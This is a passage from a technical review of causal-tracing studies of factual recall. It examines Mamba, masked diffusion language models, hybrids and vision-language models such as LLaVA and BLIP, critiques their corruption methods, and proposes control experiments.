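Much of this follows from how Endy and colleagues defined the groups. The fading rate is part of M(q, k), so a fast channel retains almost nothing of a subject that appeared several tokens earlier, and removing that channel can't do much damage. The slow third alone accounts for most of the effect, which is less predictable. When they instead removed channels from the links of the relation words, the first token or the last token, the slow and fast groups had similar effects. They describe the evidence as correlational. The knock-outs identify links that matter but can't show what information passes through them.

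### Reading a fact from the subject's vector

Sen Sharma and colleagues used a different test to study how the model extracts the answer from the subject's vector. Hernandez and colleagues devised it for transformers in 2023. It replaces everything the model does between the subject's vector and the answer with a single linear map for each relation:

F(z) ≈ β J z + b

Here z is the vector at the subject's last token in some middle layer, and F(z) is the output the model computes from it. J is the Jacobian, a matrix showing how much each number in the output changes when each number in z changes slightly. The vector b is the average of F(z) − J z, and β is a scaling factor. Sen Sharma and colleagues estimated J and b from only five facts per relation, and searched for the best layer, β and number of dimensions to keep in J. If the model computes capitals from countries roughly linearly, a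 map estimated from five countries should also give the capital of a sixth.

The map reproduced more than half the facts for 10 of the 26 factual relations in Mamba-2.8b and for 11 in Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. In both models it did badly on relations with many possible answers. Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that Mamba, like a transformer, may represent different relations in different ways.

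For the ten relations that passed, the vector at the subject's last token already contains the answer in a form that a linear map can read. This fits the account in which the lower layers gather facts about the subject and the higher layers select one. The results for the other sixteen relations are inconclusive. The vector may contain the answer in a form that no linear map can read, or the model may compute the answer later. Five examples may also be too few to estimate a map with dozens of possible outputs.

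### Does reading from left to right explain the early site?

Mamba and Pythia have very different components, but both predict text from left to right. Sen Sharma and colleagues speculate that this task, rather than architecture, makes recall concentrate at the subject's last token. In "Michael Jordan", a model can't identify the subject from "Michael" alone. At "Jordan", they write, "recognition of the subject is both possible and useful", because the result is then available at every later token. They expect future left-to-right models to show the same pattern, whatever their architecture.

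This explains why recall doesn't begin before "Jordan", but not why it doesn't begin later. At "played", a left-to-right model has access to both the full name and information about which fact is needed. Comparing Mamba with Pythia can't resolve this, since both process tokens from left to right. A model that doesn't process tokens in order is a better test.

Masked diffusion language models meet this requirement. Training hides random tokens in a text, and the model learns to fill them in from the tokens on both sides. To generate text, it starts with a row of mask tokens and fills them in over several steps. Every token can attend to every other, so the vector at "Michael" can include information from "Jordan" and "played" after the first layer.

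*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* nevertheless reports an early site at the subject's last token, mainly in the MLPs, in LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. The experiment placed eight mask tokens after the prompt and scored the correct answer at the first mask in a single pass. It used the same noise and ten-layer windows as Meng and colleagues.

How much this counts against the left-to-right explanation depends on where the models came from. A model that began as a left-to-right model could have inherited its early site. The paper describes the origins of five masked diffusion models as follows:

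| Model | Starting point | Strongest early effect |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | trained from scratch | last subject token |
| LLaDA-1.5-8B | LLaDA-8B, with further alignment training | last subject token |
| Dream-7B | Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model | last subject token |
| DiffuLLaMA-7B | LLaMA-2-7B, a left-to-right model | last subject token |
| DiffuGPT-m | GPT-2 medium, a left-to-right model | first subject token |

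Three of the five models started from left-to-right weights and LLaDA-1.5 descends from LLaDA, so only LLaDA provides independent evidence. Two other methods support its result. One used gradients to estimate the influence of each MLP output, and the other zeroed the MLP outputs ten layers at a time. Their layer-by-layer results had rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.95 with the trace, so the early site in LLaDA is probably not a side effect of the noise.

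LLaDA has an early site at the subject's last token even though it isn't trained left to right, so such training isn't necessary to produce one. But the site is much weaker in LLaDA than in LLaMA-3-8B, a left-to-right model of the same size and depth. Lower confidence can't account for the difference, which remains among facts with similar clean probabilities. For facts with clean probabilities between 0.4 and 0.5, the peak recovered 14% of the lost probability in LLaDA and 78% in LLaMA-3. For those between 0.9 and 1.0, it recovered 49% and 86%.

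Dream's peaks were also weaker than Qwen2.5's, at 41% to 72% of the height depending on the clean probability. LLaDA's were 18% to 57% as high as LLaMA-3's. We would expect this if left-to-right training strengthened the early site and Dream kept some of that strength. However, LLaDA and LLaMA-3 were trained on different data, so reading order may not be the only cause.

DiffuGPT-m, which is GPT-2 medium converted to masked prediction, gives the explanation a little support. The strongest early effect was at the subject's last token in GPT-2 medium, but at the first token after conversion. However, the model has only 355 million parameters, and the other two converted models kept their peak at the last token.

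*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) found something similar in mT5, a transformer whose encoder processes the whole prompt in both directions before a decoder generates the answer. The early site in mT5 was also at the subject's last token, but the first token had almost as much effect, and the site extended across all the encoder's layers.

Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, traced LLaDA without noise. They used mask tokens to hide the answer in the clean run, as in the model's training, and to hide both the answer and the subject in the corrupted run. Restoring windows of ten layers again had nearly all its effect at the subject's tokens, mostly through the MLPs. Their main results treat the subject's tokens as a group, so they don't show whether the last one matters most.

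They also found that the subject's vector receives information about the relation almost immediately. Restoring the first layer's attention output recovered 24% of the lost probability. Restoring the MLP outputs of the next eight layers recovered 78%, and restoring both recovered 94%. No single MLP layer contributed more than about 3%.

Guo and colleagues then restricted what the subject's tokens could read in the first layer. When those tokens could read only the relation words, the attention output kept 84% of its effect, compared with 21% when they could read only the subject's own tokens. They infer that the first layer adds the relation to the subject's vector and that the MLPs of the next eight layers look up the specific fact.

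This differs from the account of left-to-right models, in which the subject's vector collects many facts and a later token selects one. In "Michael Jordan professionally played", a left-to-right model can't use the relation at "Jordan" because the relation comes later. But the difference depends on word order. In "The capital of France is", the relation comes first, so a left-to-right model could also use it at "France".

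Guo and colleagues also reversed the task, showing the answer and hiding the subject, and the early effect moved to the answer's tokens. So in a masked diffusion model, recall begins at whichever name is visible, even if it is not the grammatical subject.

A weaker version of the left-to-right explanation fits these results best. Recall starts at the subject's tokens because the model must identify the subject to retrieve a fact about it, whether or not it processes tokens in order. Left-to-right processing probably concentrates the effect on the last subject token, and it determines whether the relation is already available there.

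### Hybrids: facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

Hybrids of attention and recurrence also predict text from left to right, so Sen Sharma and colleagues would expect recall in them to begin at the subject's last token. Testing this requires tracing facts that a hybrid learned in training, but the published experiments test recall from the prompt.

Afendulev and colleagues, who combined the attention memory of one context with the recurrent memory of another, also tested models with only one of the two memories. With only attention memory, Qwen3.5-4B retrieved the right dictionary entry in 89% of cases and the right list item in 98%. Falcon-H1-3B did so in 64% and 83% of cases. With only recurrent memory, both models scored zero, and none of the nine hybrids tested exceeded 2%.

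The recurrent memory does, however, seem to preserve the general meaning of a text, though not its exact words. Afendulev and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B lists of related words, such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", and asked whether a related word missing from the list, such as "sleep", had been in it. With only its recurrent memory, the model wrongly answered yes for 87% of these lists, compared with 10% when the missing word was unrelated.

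None of this shows that a hybrid needs attention to recall facts stored in its weights. Mamba-2.8b recalls such facts without any attention layers, even though its recurrent memory has a fixed size.

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) also studies recall from the input. It trains a transformer, a recurrent model and a hybrid on synthetic tasks and compares them. In one task, the model must update a set of pointers and then use them to look up values. The recurrent model's difficulty with recall matches the theoretical limits of a fixed-size memory, but the tasks don't involve facts learned in training.

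No published study seems to have traced facts stored in a hybrid's weights. Doing so would require corrupting the subject and separately restoring the outputs of the attention, recurrent and MLP components at the subject's last token. The MLPs would be especially interesting, since Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 have them and Mamba-2.8b doesn't. If restoring the MLP outputs alone had a strong effect at the early site, a hybrid would resemble Pythia more than Mamba, even though many of its layers are recurrent.

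## Tracing a vision-language model by rewording the question

Facts are harder to trace in vision-language models, which answer questions about images, than in text-only models, because the question may not name the subject. If a user shows the model a photo of the Space Needle and asks "Which city is this building located in?", the model must get the subject from the photo before it can answer "Seattle".

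In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) adapted causal tracing to questions like this one. They concluded that vision-language models retrieve facts from earlier layers than text-only models do. But their method changes only the words of the question, not the image, which may explain much of that result.

### How a LLaVA-type model reads an image

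LLaVA is a family of open vision-language models with three parts. The vision encoder, a network called CLIP, cuts the image into square patches and produces a vector for each one. The projection, a much smaller network, converts these vectors into the format of the language model's token embeddings. The converted vectors are the visual tokens, and the language model processes them in one sequence with the text:

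v(1), …, v(N), e(1), …, e(M)

Here each v is a visual token and each e is the embedding of a text token. LLaVA has 576 visual tokens, one for each patch in a 24-by-24 grid. The 7-billion-parameter version uses Vicuna-7B, a fine-tuned LLaMA model, as its language model. Vicuna-7B has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, according to *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks* (2025).

The visual tokens come before the question, and attention only carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. A text token such as "building" can therefore attend to the visual tokens in every layer, but the visual tokens receive no information from the question.

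Other vision-language models, such as Flamingo, add layers in which the text attends to the vision encoder's output. Basu and colleagues chose the projection design because it had recently done better on popular benchmarks. They traced LLaVA-7B and multimodal Phi-2, which feeds 729 visual tokens into a small Microsoft language model.

### Why noise didn't work

In a text-only model, experimenters usually have to add noise to fewer than five token embeddings to hide the subject. Basu and colleagues had to add noise to all 576 visual tokens and the words "this building" to hide the Space Needle from LLaVA. Restoring MLP or attention outputs then recovered almost nothing, even in windows of ten layers.

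They blame the amount of noise, which makes it hard to return the model to its clean state. The trace probably adds to the problem by restoring only one token position at a time. If information about the building is spread over many visual tokens, restoring one leaves the others noisy.

### Replacing "this building" with "Taj Mahal"

Their alternative, MultiModalCausalTrace, corrupts the question. It relies on what they call constraints, the words that a correct answer must satisfy. A visual constraint refers to something in the image, such as "this building". A textual constraint adds a condition in words, such as "2006" in a request for a film "this director" made in 2006.

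In the clean run, the model receives the photo of the Space Needle and the original question, and the experimenter records the probability of "Seattle". In the corrupted run, the photo stays the same but "Taj Mahal" replaces "this building" in the question. The model can now answer without using the photo, so the probability of "Seattle" should be low.

The restored run starts from the reworded question. The experimenter copies in the clean output of an MLP or attention block at one token position, for a single layer or a window of layers, and repeats this across all positions and layers. The score is the raw indirect effect, which here is the rise in the probability of "Seattle" from the corrupted run to the restored run. Basu and colleagues don't divide it by the total effect, so differences in how much the rewording lowers that probability in each model can also affect the comparison between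 models.

The experimenter tries restoring every position, but restoring most of them can't have any effect. The image is the same in both runs and the visual tokens can't attend to the question, so their states are identical at every layer. Restoring them replaces each vector with itself. The same is true of the words before "this building". Only the replaced words and the tokens after them can have an effect in the trace, however important the visual tokens are to the answer.

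The rewording resembles the swaps that Zhang and Nanda recommend, but it also changes how the model identifies the subject. When they replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, both prompts named a landmark and required the model to recall its location. Here, the model has to find the subject in the image when the prompt says "this building", while "Taj Mahal" names it directly. The trace will therefore pick up whatever makes the model use the image, along with anything it recalls about the building.

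### The VQA-Constraints questions

Basu and colleagues built a dataset of 9,700 questions about images, VQA-Constraints, and marked the constraints in each question. It has three sources:

| Part | Questions | Origin | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA | 5,000 | existing image questions that require outside knowledge | "What sport can you use this for?" |
| Multimodal Movies | 1,500 | text questions about film directors, with photos added | "Name a movie directed by this director?" |
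| Multimodal Known | 1,200 | the text prompts Meng and colleagues used for GPT, with photos added | "This building is located in which city?" |

These parts add up to 7,700, and the paper doesn't account for the other 2,000. Each question in a separate set of 650 combines a visual and a textual constraint; 150 of them come from OK-VQA and 500 are about films.

For Multimodal Known, Basu and colleagues replaced each subject's name with a phrase such as "this building" and searched Bing for a matching photo. They found photos of the film directors the same way, and checked all the downloaded images by hand. They used GPT-4 to mark the constraints in OK-VQA and Multimodal Known, giving it 100 hand-marked examples for each, and corrected its mistakes. The film questions follow a template, so their visual constraint is always "this director".

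Some questions depend more than others on a fact about a particular thing. To name the city a building is in, the model has to recognize the building and recall its location. Another OK-VQA question, "What flavor is this pastry?", depends much more on what the pastry looks like. An early site that appears in all three parts of the dataset may therefore not be specific to facts about named entities.

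### Earlier layers and smaller windows

For questions with only a visual constraint, restoring early MLP outputs at the constraint's words had a strong effect in LLaVA-7B. Restoring early attention outputs also had an effect, though a weaker one when Basu and colleagues restored a single layer. For comparison, they traced Vicuna-7B, LLaVA's text-only relative, on the original questions from the Known dataset, which name the subject.

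| Model and position | Layers with strong effects | Smallest useful window |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B, visual constraint | MLPs in layers 1 to 4 | 1 layer |
| Vicuna-7B, named subject | MLPs in layers 4 to 7 | 5 layers |
| LLaVA-7B, textual constraint in a two-constraint question | early and middle MLP and attention layers | 6 layers |

A window of one layer was enough in LLaVA, but windows of three gave more consistent results across questions. The early site appeared in all three parts of the dataset. Multimodal Phi-2 also had early sites in both its MLP and attention layers, again with windows of one layer.

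Basu and colleagues inferred that vision-language models retrieve information from earlier layers than text-only models do and use less of their "parametric memory" (the facts stored in their weights). They took the larger windows for two-constraint questions as a sign that the model needs more of this memory to satisfy both constraints.

The difference in layers is smaller than it looks. A five-layer window centred on layer 4 covers layers 2 to 6, so much of what the experimenter restores in Vicuna overlaps with the early site in LLaVA. The difference in window size is more striking, but window size only shows how many clean outputs the experimenter had to supply before the corrupted run produced the answer again, not how much memory the model used.

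### From the image to the answer

Tracing the reworded question can't show how information leaves the visual tokens, because those tokens never change. Basu and colleagues instead measured attention contributions, the vectors that attention adds to one token from another. The contribution from token j to token i in layer l is:

a(i, j, l) = Σ over heads of A(i, j) · h(j) · W_v · W_o

For each attention head, A(i, j) is the weight that token i gives to token j, and h(j) is the residual stream vector at token j before the layer. The matrices W_v and W_o turn h(j) into the vector that the head adds to token i. This vector is a better guide to the information flow than the attention weight alone, since a token with a high weight may still contribute a small vector.

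In LLaVA, the image contributed most to the last word of the visual constraint in the first attention layer, through roughly the last 36 visual tokens (numbers 540 to 576). This held in all three parts of the dataset. Basu and colleagues hypothesize that these tokens summarize the image information relevant to the question.

The last 36 visual tokens might summarize the image, but they can't select what is relevant to a particular question, because neither CLIP nor the visual tokens have access to its words. The tokens follow the patches row by row, so the last 36 come from the bottom row and a half of the image, which we wouldn't expect to be the most useful part of every photo. CLIP could have gathered information about the whole image there. It's also possible that "building" attends to these tokens simply because they are the closest visual tokens in the sequence.

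Basu and colleagues then measured the contributions from the last word of the visual constraint to the last token of the question, where the model begins its answer. These were largest in layers 16 and 17, well after the early site. They were also larger when LLaVA answered correctly than when it didn't, so Basu and colleagues tested whether their average over the two layers could predict errors.

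On Multimodal Known, the average attention score had an AUROC of 0.63. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. The model's confidence, the probability it assigns to the token it generates, had a higher AUROC of 0.76. The attention score is available about halfway through the network, while confidence requires a full pass, but with an AUROC of 0.63 the attention score is only a rough early warning.

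Attention contributions show the size of the vector that one token adds to another, but they aren't interventions, and later layers might not use that vector or might cancel it out. To test whether the answer depends on the last 36 visual tokens, an experimenter would have to block their links to "building" in the first layer and check whether "Seattle" becomes less likely. Testing layers 16 and 17 would require a similar knock-out between "building" and the end of the question.

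*Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) provides some causal evidence for the later step. It traced visual and text tokens and found that middle-layer attention at the last token is critical for combining information from the two. But the last token can also attend to the visual tokens directly, without going through "this building", in which case the MLPs at "this building" might contribute little to recalling the fact.

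### Restoring a fact or restoring a phrase

The early site in LLaVA has a simpler explanation than facts being stored in earlier layers. The corrupted run still contains an intact photo of the Space Needle, and the model answers about the Taj Mahal only because the question names it. If restoring early MLP outputs makes the model treat that name as "this building" again, later layers can use the photo to recall the city as usual. The probability of "Seattle" would rise even if layers 1 to 4 contained no facts about the Space Needle.

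The structure of the residual stream makes this plausible. In the restored run, the embedding at the replaced words still comes from "Taj Mahal", but some of the MLP outputs added to it come from "this building". If those outputs are large enough, the resulting vector may be similar enough to the one for "this building" that the later layers respond as they would to the original phrase.

This would also explain why LLaVA needs a smaller window. "This building" is an ordinary phrase that needs little processing, while a text-only model has to combine "Space" and "Needle" and work out which structure they name. Restoring one layer might be enough to recover "this building" but not "Space Needle".

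The two-constraint questions fit this explanation too. A textual constraint such as "2006" supplies information that isn't in the image, and its position required a window of at least six layers, close to the five in Vicuna. However, Basu and colleagues allow either noise or replacement words for textual constraints, so the type of corruption may also have affected the window size.

The comparison with Vicuna doesn't rule this out. Basu and colleagues say they applied the same method to both models, though they don't list the replacement words for Vicuna. Even with identical replacements, the corruption would remove different information from each model. When "Taj Mahal" replaces "Space Needle" in a text-only question, nothing else in the input identifies the Space Needle, so the restored states must bring that information back. In LLaVA, the photo still supplies it. We could therefore see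 an earlier site in LLaVA even if both models recalled the fact in the same layers.

The best argument for the storage claim is that the image contributes most strongly to "building" in the first attention layer, just before the early MLPs. Those MLPs could receive information about the pictured building and use it to retrieve facts. But we can't tell from the size of the contribution whether it identifies the Space Needle or only conveys something general, such as that the image shows a tall structure.

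### Experiments that could tell the difference

Copying states between different photos could separate the two explanations. The experimenter would give the model a photo of the Eiffel Tower, ask which city "this building" is in, and save the early MLP outputs at those two words. They would then copy these outputs into the corrupted run with the Space Needle photo and the words "Taj Mahal". If the outputs only restore the phrase, the model should use the photo in its input and answer "Seattle". If they carry the identity of the pictured building or a fact about it, the answer should move towards "Paris".

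Another option is to keep the words the same and change the photo. The clean run would use a photo of the Space Needle and the corrupted run a photo of another building, with "this building" in both questions. Any difference at those words would have to come from the image. A strong effect from restoring early MLP outputs there would support Basu and colleagues, while an effect only in later layers would suggest that the early site they found came from the rewording.

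A positive result in either test wouldn't prove that the early MLP weights store the fact, because the MLPs might only pass on the building's identity for later layers to use. But a negative result would remove the main evidence for early storage.

An easier control would use questions whose answers are visible in the image, such as the color of a building. If rewording these questions produced the same early site, the site couldn't be specific to recalling facts.

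Reversing the original trace, which Heimersheim and Nanda call "noising", wouldn't distinguish between the two explanations. Early states from "Taj Mahal" would replace those from "this building" in the clean run. Under either explanation, the model would become less likely to answer "Seattle", either because it had lost the fact or because it was now answering a question about the Taj Mahal.

Basu and colleagues tested the storage claim in another way by editing the weights of early MLPs, using a method they call MultEdit.

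### What later experiments suggest

No later study appears to have raised the rewording objection against Basu and colleagues or copied early states between photos as described above. But several have produced relevant evidence, most of which counts against early storage.

In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) corrupted either the image or the text in LLaVA-1.5-7B and in BLIP, a model with separate layers for attending to the image. When they corrupted the text, restoring MLP outputs had its main effect in early to middle layers. When they corrupted the image, the main effect was in the middle layers. We would expect this if changing the words moved the site to earlier layers. But they changed the answer options in the question rather than the phrase that refers to the image, so they didn't repeat Basu and colleagues' experiment.

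Probing, which trains a classifier to read information from a model's internal states, gives mixed evidence. *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks* reports that some visual information reaches the last token of LLaVA-1.5 in layers 1 to 4, but that the model mainly integrates the image with the question in layers 5 to 13. Layers 1 to 4 might therefore be too early for the model to recall a fact that depends on both. This evidence is weaker than evidence from an intervention, because probes can detect information that the model doesn't use.

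*Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (2026) did intervene, by adding noise to the hidden states of a LLaVA model based on Vicuna. Noise in layers 0 to 7 lowered the model's score on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, by 13.4 percentage points, and noise in layers 16 to 32 lowered it by 19.8. The score therefore depends on the later layers as well as the early ones. But the later range contains about twice as many layers, so we can't infer much from the comparison about where the model recalls facts.

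Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, studied factual questions about pictured entities and reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Basu and colleagues. They added noise to the image tokens of three LLaVA models and found strong effects only at the last token, in middle to late layers. The underlying language models had an early MLP site when the question named the entity, but the LLaVA models had no such site when the entity appeared in an image.

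Their result also shows that noise can produce a usable trace in LLaVA. They chose the noise strength separately for each model and estimated the effects from gradients, whereas Basu and colleagues restored the states directly. These differences might explain why they found a late site and Basu and colleagues found nothing. A gradient estimate can also miss an effect that a full restoration would reveal, so their failure to find an early site isn't conclusive.

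The experiment closest to the photo swap comes from Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*. They kept the question the same and degraded the image with blur, noise or low light until the model answered incorrectly. They then simultaneously restored the clean residual stream vectors at every token after the image. At the first layer they tested, this recovered only 1% to 3% of the lost answers across seven models. In LLaVA-1.5, recovery didn't exceed half until about layer 9.

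Much of the information the model needed seems to have still been in the visual tokens after layer 4. If the MLPs in layers 1 to 4 had already retrieved it, restoring every text token just after those layers should have recovered most of the answers, because the restored vectors include the MLPs' outputs, but it didn't. However, the questions came from MMBench and were about things such as emotions and the positions of objects. Bhutani and colleagues didn't test whether a fact about a recognized entity, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, reaches the text tokens at the same depth.

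## Tracing a vision-language model by corrupting the image

When Basu and colleagues reworded the question, the visual tokens stayed the same in every run, so their trace couldn't show what happens to those tokens. Corrupting the image changes the visual tokens and keeps the question fixed, so any difference between the clean and corrupted runs must come from the image.

Researchers corrupt the image by adding noise to its pixels, adding noise to the vectors that the vision encoder produces, or replacing the photo with a similar one. The choice of method can change which layers appear to matter.

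### The first tool, built for BLIP

BLIP's image encoder turns the photo into vectors. Its question encoder reads these vectors through cross-attention, in which text tokens attend to the image instead of to one another. A decoder then produces an answer from the question encoder's output. The question encoder and the decoder each have 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11.

In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Palit, Pandey and colleagues introduced what they called the first causal tracing tool for a vision-language model. They corrupted the image encoder's 577 output vectors rather than the photo itself. For each image, they drew random noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5, and multiplied every vector by it. They then restored one token's state at one layer and calculated the normalized indirect effect on the probability of the correct answer.

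They traced 200 questions about color, such as "What is the color of the animal?", from the COCO-QA dataset. BLIP answered 80% of the color questions correctly, but only 26% of the location questions and 3% of the counting questions. The counting score was low partly because BLIP writes numbers as digits, while the dataset's answers spell them out.

In the question encoder, only layer 11 had a large effect, and it did so at every token. In the decoder, the effect was concentrated in layers 9 to 11. Palit and colleagues considered two explanations: BLIP might not use the image until the final layers, or the final layers might override what earlier layers contribute.

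The design of the trace favors the second explanation. The question encoder reads the image vectors again in every layer, and these vectors stay noisy throughout the restored run. If the experimenter restores a token's state at layer 5, six more layers add noisy image information to it. A state restored at layer 11 avoids this within the question encoder because no encoder layers follow. The decoder has a similar problem because it keeps reading the question encoder's output, which is still mostly corrupted.

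### Matched photos instead of noise

Golovanevsky and colleagues, including Palit, replaced the noise with a second photo. Their method, NOTICE, pairs photos that differ in one meaningful respect, such as a puppy and a goat, each lying on grass. This is the visual equivalent of swapping one subject for another in a text prompt. The pairs came from three datasets: one varies the subject, verb or object of a scene, another the state of an object, and the third the emotion on a face.

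The question always offered two answers, as in "Is this person feeling happy or angry?" In the corrupted run, the model received the question with the wrong photo. The experimenters then restored the output of an MLP or attention block at one text token and one layer, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

Repeating the experiment with Gaussian noise changed which MLP layers stood out in both BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B. The MLPs had their main effects in the early and middle layers with matched photos, whereas only the last MLP layer stood out with noise. Someone who had seen only the noise results might have concluded that the MLPs contribute nothing until the last layer.

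Two photos of different animals also differ in background, lighting and many other details. To check whether this mattered, Golovanevsky and colleagues used an image generator to repaint part of a photo, for example turning the sand under a seated man into a chair. The results closely resembled those from the matched photos, so these incidental differences probably don't explain the middle-layer effects.

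Golovanevsky and colleagues prefer matched photos partly because the results agree with earlier work on language models, including that of Meng and colleagues. That is a weak reason if the aim is to find out whether the transformer finding carries over to images, because it credits the method for reproducing the result it is supposed to test. Their better reason, which Zhang and Nanda share, is the objection that noise creates unnatural inputs.

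They then restored individual attention heads and scored them by logit difference. They called a head "universal" if its effect was at least two standard deviations above the average across tasks. BLIP had three such heads:

| Head in BLIP | Corruption that revealed it | Apparent function |
|---|---|---|
| layer 3, head 0 | image and text | links a word to the matching part of the image |
| layer 5, head 3 | image | directs attention away from the object |
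| layer 0, head 11 | text | reduces attention to uninformative patches that attract too much of it |

Seven of LLaVA's heads mattered under both kinds of corruption, and all seven seemed to reduce attention to uninformative patches. Golovanevsky and colleagues concluded that BLIP's cross-attention heads connect words to objects in the image and that LLaVA's self-attention heads don't. The restorations show that these heads affect the answer, but the evidence for their functions is weaker because it comes from inspecting attention maps.

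### Fine-grained cross-modal tracing

*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) still described the use of causal tracing in multimodal models as relatively limited. Later that year, *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presented a more detailed trace. Its method, Fine-grained Cross-modal Causal Tracing (FCCT), covers both visual and text tokens.

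They chose 500 photos from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and asked the model about objects that were present, with questions like "Is there a dog in the image?" In the corrupted run, they added Gaussian noise to the whole photo before it entered the vision encoder. This lowered the probability of "yes", and they scored each restoration by the share of that drop it recovered.

They divided the tokens into seven groups: the visual tokens before, on and after the object; the text tokens just after the image; the words naming the object; the later text tokens; and the last token of the prompt. Each restoration replaced the attention output, the MLP output or the residual stream vector in one layer, for all tokens in a group at once. They ran this on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat, whose language models each have 32 layers.

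Besides the effect of middle-layer attention at the last token, they found that the MLP effects moved from the object's visual tokens in early layers to the words naming it in middle layers and to the last token in deep layers. The residual stream's main effects were at the visual tokens in layers 0 to 10 and at the last token in layers 18 to 31.

Restoring clean residual stream states near the input or the output brings back the image or the answer almost directly, so the results at these two ends are as unsurprising as the late site in GPT models. The informative findings are the depth at which the effect moves from one end to the other and the components involved in between.

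The correct answer was also always "yes", so a restored state could score well by making the model more likely to say "yes" to any question, even if the state carried no information about the dog. Running the same trace on questions about absent objects, where the correct answer is "no", would have tested this.

### Was it the first trace with image noise?

Li and colleagues write that they were the first to propose causal tracing with controlled Gaussian noise on input images. This is true only in the narrow sense that they put the noise in the pixels. Palit and colleagues had traced BLIP two years earlier by adding Gaussian noise to the image encoder's output. Basu and colleagues had also tried noise on LLaVA's visual tokens before they switched to rewording the question. Li and colleagues, who cite both studies, also extended the tracing to cover the visual tokens along with the text.

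The results could depend heavily on where the noise enters. When noise is added to the pixels, the vision encoder produces the vectors it would for any grainy photo, but noise added after the encoder can produce vectors that no photo would. This may be why Li and colleagues found middle-layer effects in LLaVA-1.5-7B, while Golovanevsky and colleagues singled out the last MLP layer when they used noise on the same model. The two studies also used different questions and scores, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause.

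Adding noise after the encoder remains common. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds noise of three standard deviations to all visual tokens at layer 0, which reduces accuracy to chance. It then restores single components and scores them by logit difference. The experiments cover Qwen3-VL, LLaVA, InternVL3 and Llama-3.2-Vision. Each family needs its own adapter because the image enters each language model differently.

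### Using the trace against hallucination

Vision-language models often hallucinate objects, describing things that aren't in the picture. Li and colleagues suspected that useful information about the image fades in the later layers, so they took outputs from the layers with the strongest causal effects and added them again later in the model.

For attention at the last token, the new output of layer l is:

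a'(l) = a(l) + λ Σ R(k) a(k)

The sum runs over source layers k below l. R(k) is the share of the lost probability that restoring layer k recovered in the trace, and λ sets the overall strength. The method then rescales a'(l) to the original length of a(l), so the intervention changes only the vector's direction. It treats the MLP outputs the same way. Li and colleagues used three source layers and ten target layers for each component.

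On POPE, a test that asks whether an object is in the picture, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.2% in the hardest setting. POPE also asks about absent objects, so a general tendency to answer "yes" wouldn't produce this gain. When the model described images freely, the share of sentences with a hallucinated object fell from 52.8% to 34.6%. Generating each token took 36.5 milliseconds instead of 36.0. The gain on POPE was much smaller for the newer Qwen2-VL-7B, which went from 88.5% to 89.0%.

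Further tests on LLaVA show how much of this depends on the trace:

| Version of the intervention | Accuracy on POPE |
|---|---|
| none | 78.96% |
| first ten layers only | 78.46% |
| last ten layers only | 80.42% |
| without weighting by causal effect | 84.42% |
| full method | 85.17% |

Intervening in the middle layers clearly works better than intervening at either end. But weighting the layers by their measured effects added less than one percentage point, and the published tests don't include randomly chosen middle layers. The results therefore support the trace's broad finding about depth more strongly than its ranking of individual layers.

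### Inside the vision encoder

The traces above start at the vision encoder's output or later, so they can't show which parts of the encoder matter. In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) traced the encoder. They began with CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text such as "the lady with the blue shirt". They added Gaussian noise to the image, restored one visual token at one layer, and measured how much of the drop in score this reversed.

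Each visual token starts as one patch of the picture, so they could check whether the tokens with the strongest effects lay on the target. They measured overlap as the area shared by the patch and a box around the target, divided by the total area the two cover. Across 100 examples, the correlation between a token's causal effect and its overlap was only 0.062. One token recovered 72% of the lost similarity although its overlap was 0.049, and several other tokens with strong effects didn't touch the target at all.

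They repeated the trace in six larger models, including LLaVA, DeepSeek-VL and InternVL, corrupting the images with blur and with the kind of noise used to train diffusion models. The average correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.09. Most were averaged over six to ten runs, but SmolVLM had only one.

The overlap measure may exaggerate the mismatch. A patch that lies entirely inside a box 20 times its size has an overlap of 1/20, or 0.05, so the token with an overlap of 0.049 could have been completely inside the target. The measure also gives higher values to patches in small boxes than in large ones, which could weaken a correlation across pictures. The share of each patch that lies inside the box would be a better measure.

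The tokens with no overlap are more convincing, but they don't show that the model ignores the target. Each encoder layer mixes information between patches, so a token that began as a piece of the background may later contain information about the lady in the blue shirt. Kumar S and colleagues have good evidence that causal importance doesn't follow the picture's layout, but much less evidence about what the important tokens represent.

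In *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026) corrupted pictures in 15 ways, using 100 pictures for each. They then restored the attention or MLP output of one encoder block for all tokens at once. Corruption reduced the difference between the correct option's logit and the average logit of the incorrect ones, and their score was the share of that loss that the restoration recovered.

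In one encoder, restoring the output of the last block's MLP recovered almost everything. Piórczyński and colleagues don't attribute this effect to the MLP itself, because its output made up most of the length of the vector leaving the block. Restoring it therefore replaced nearly the whole vector with the clean one.

### How long the image can still repair an answer

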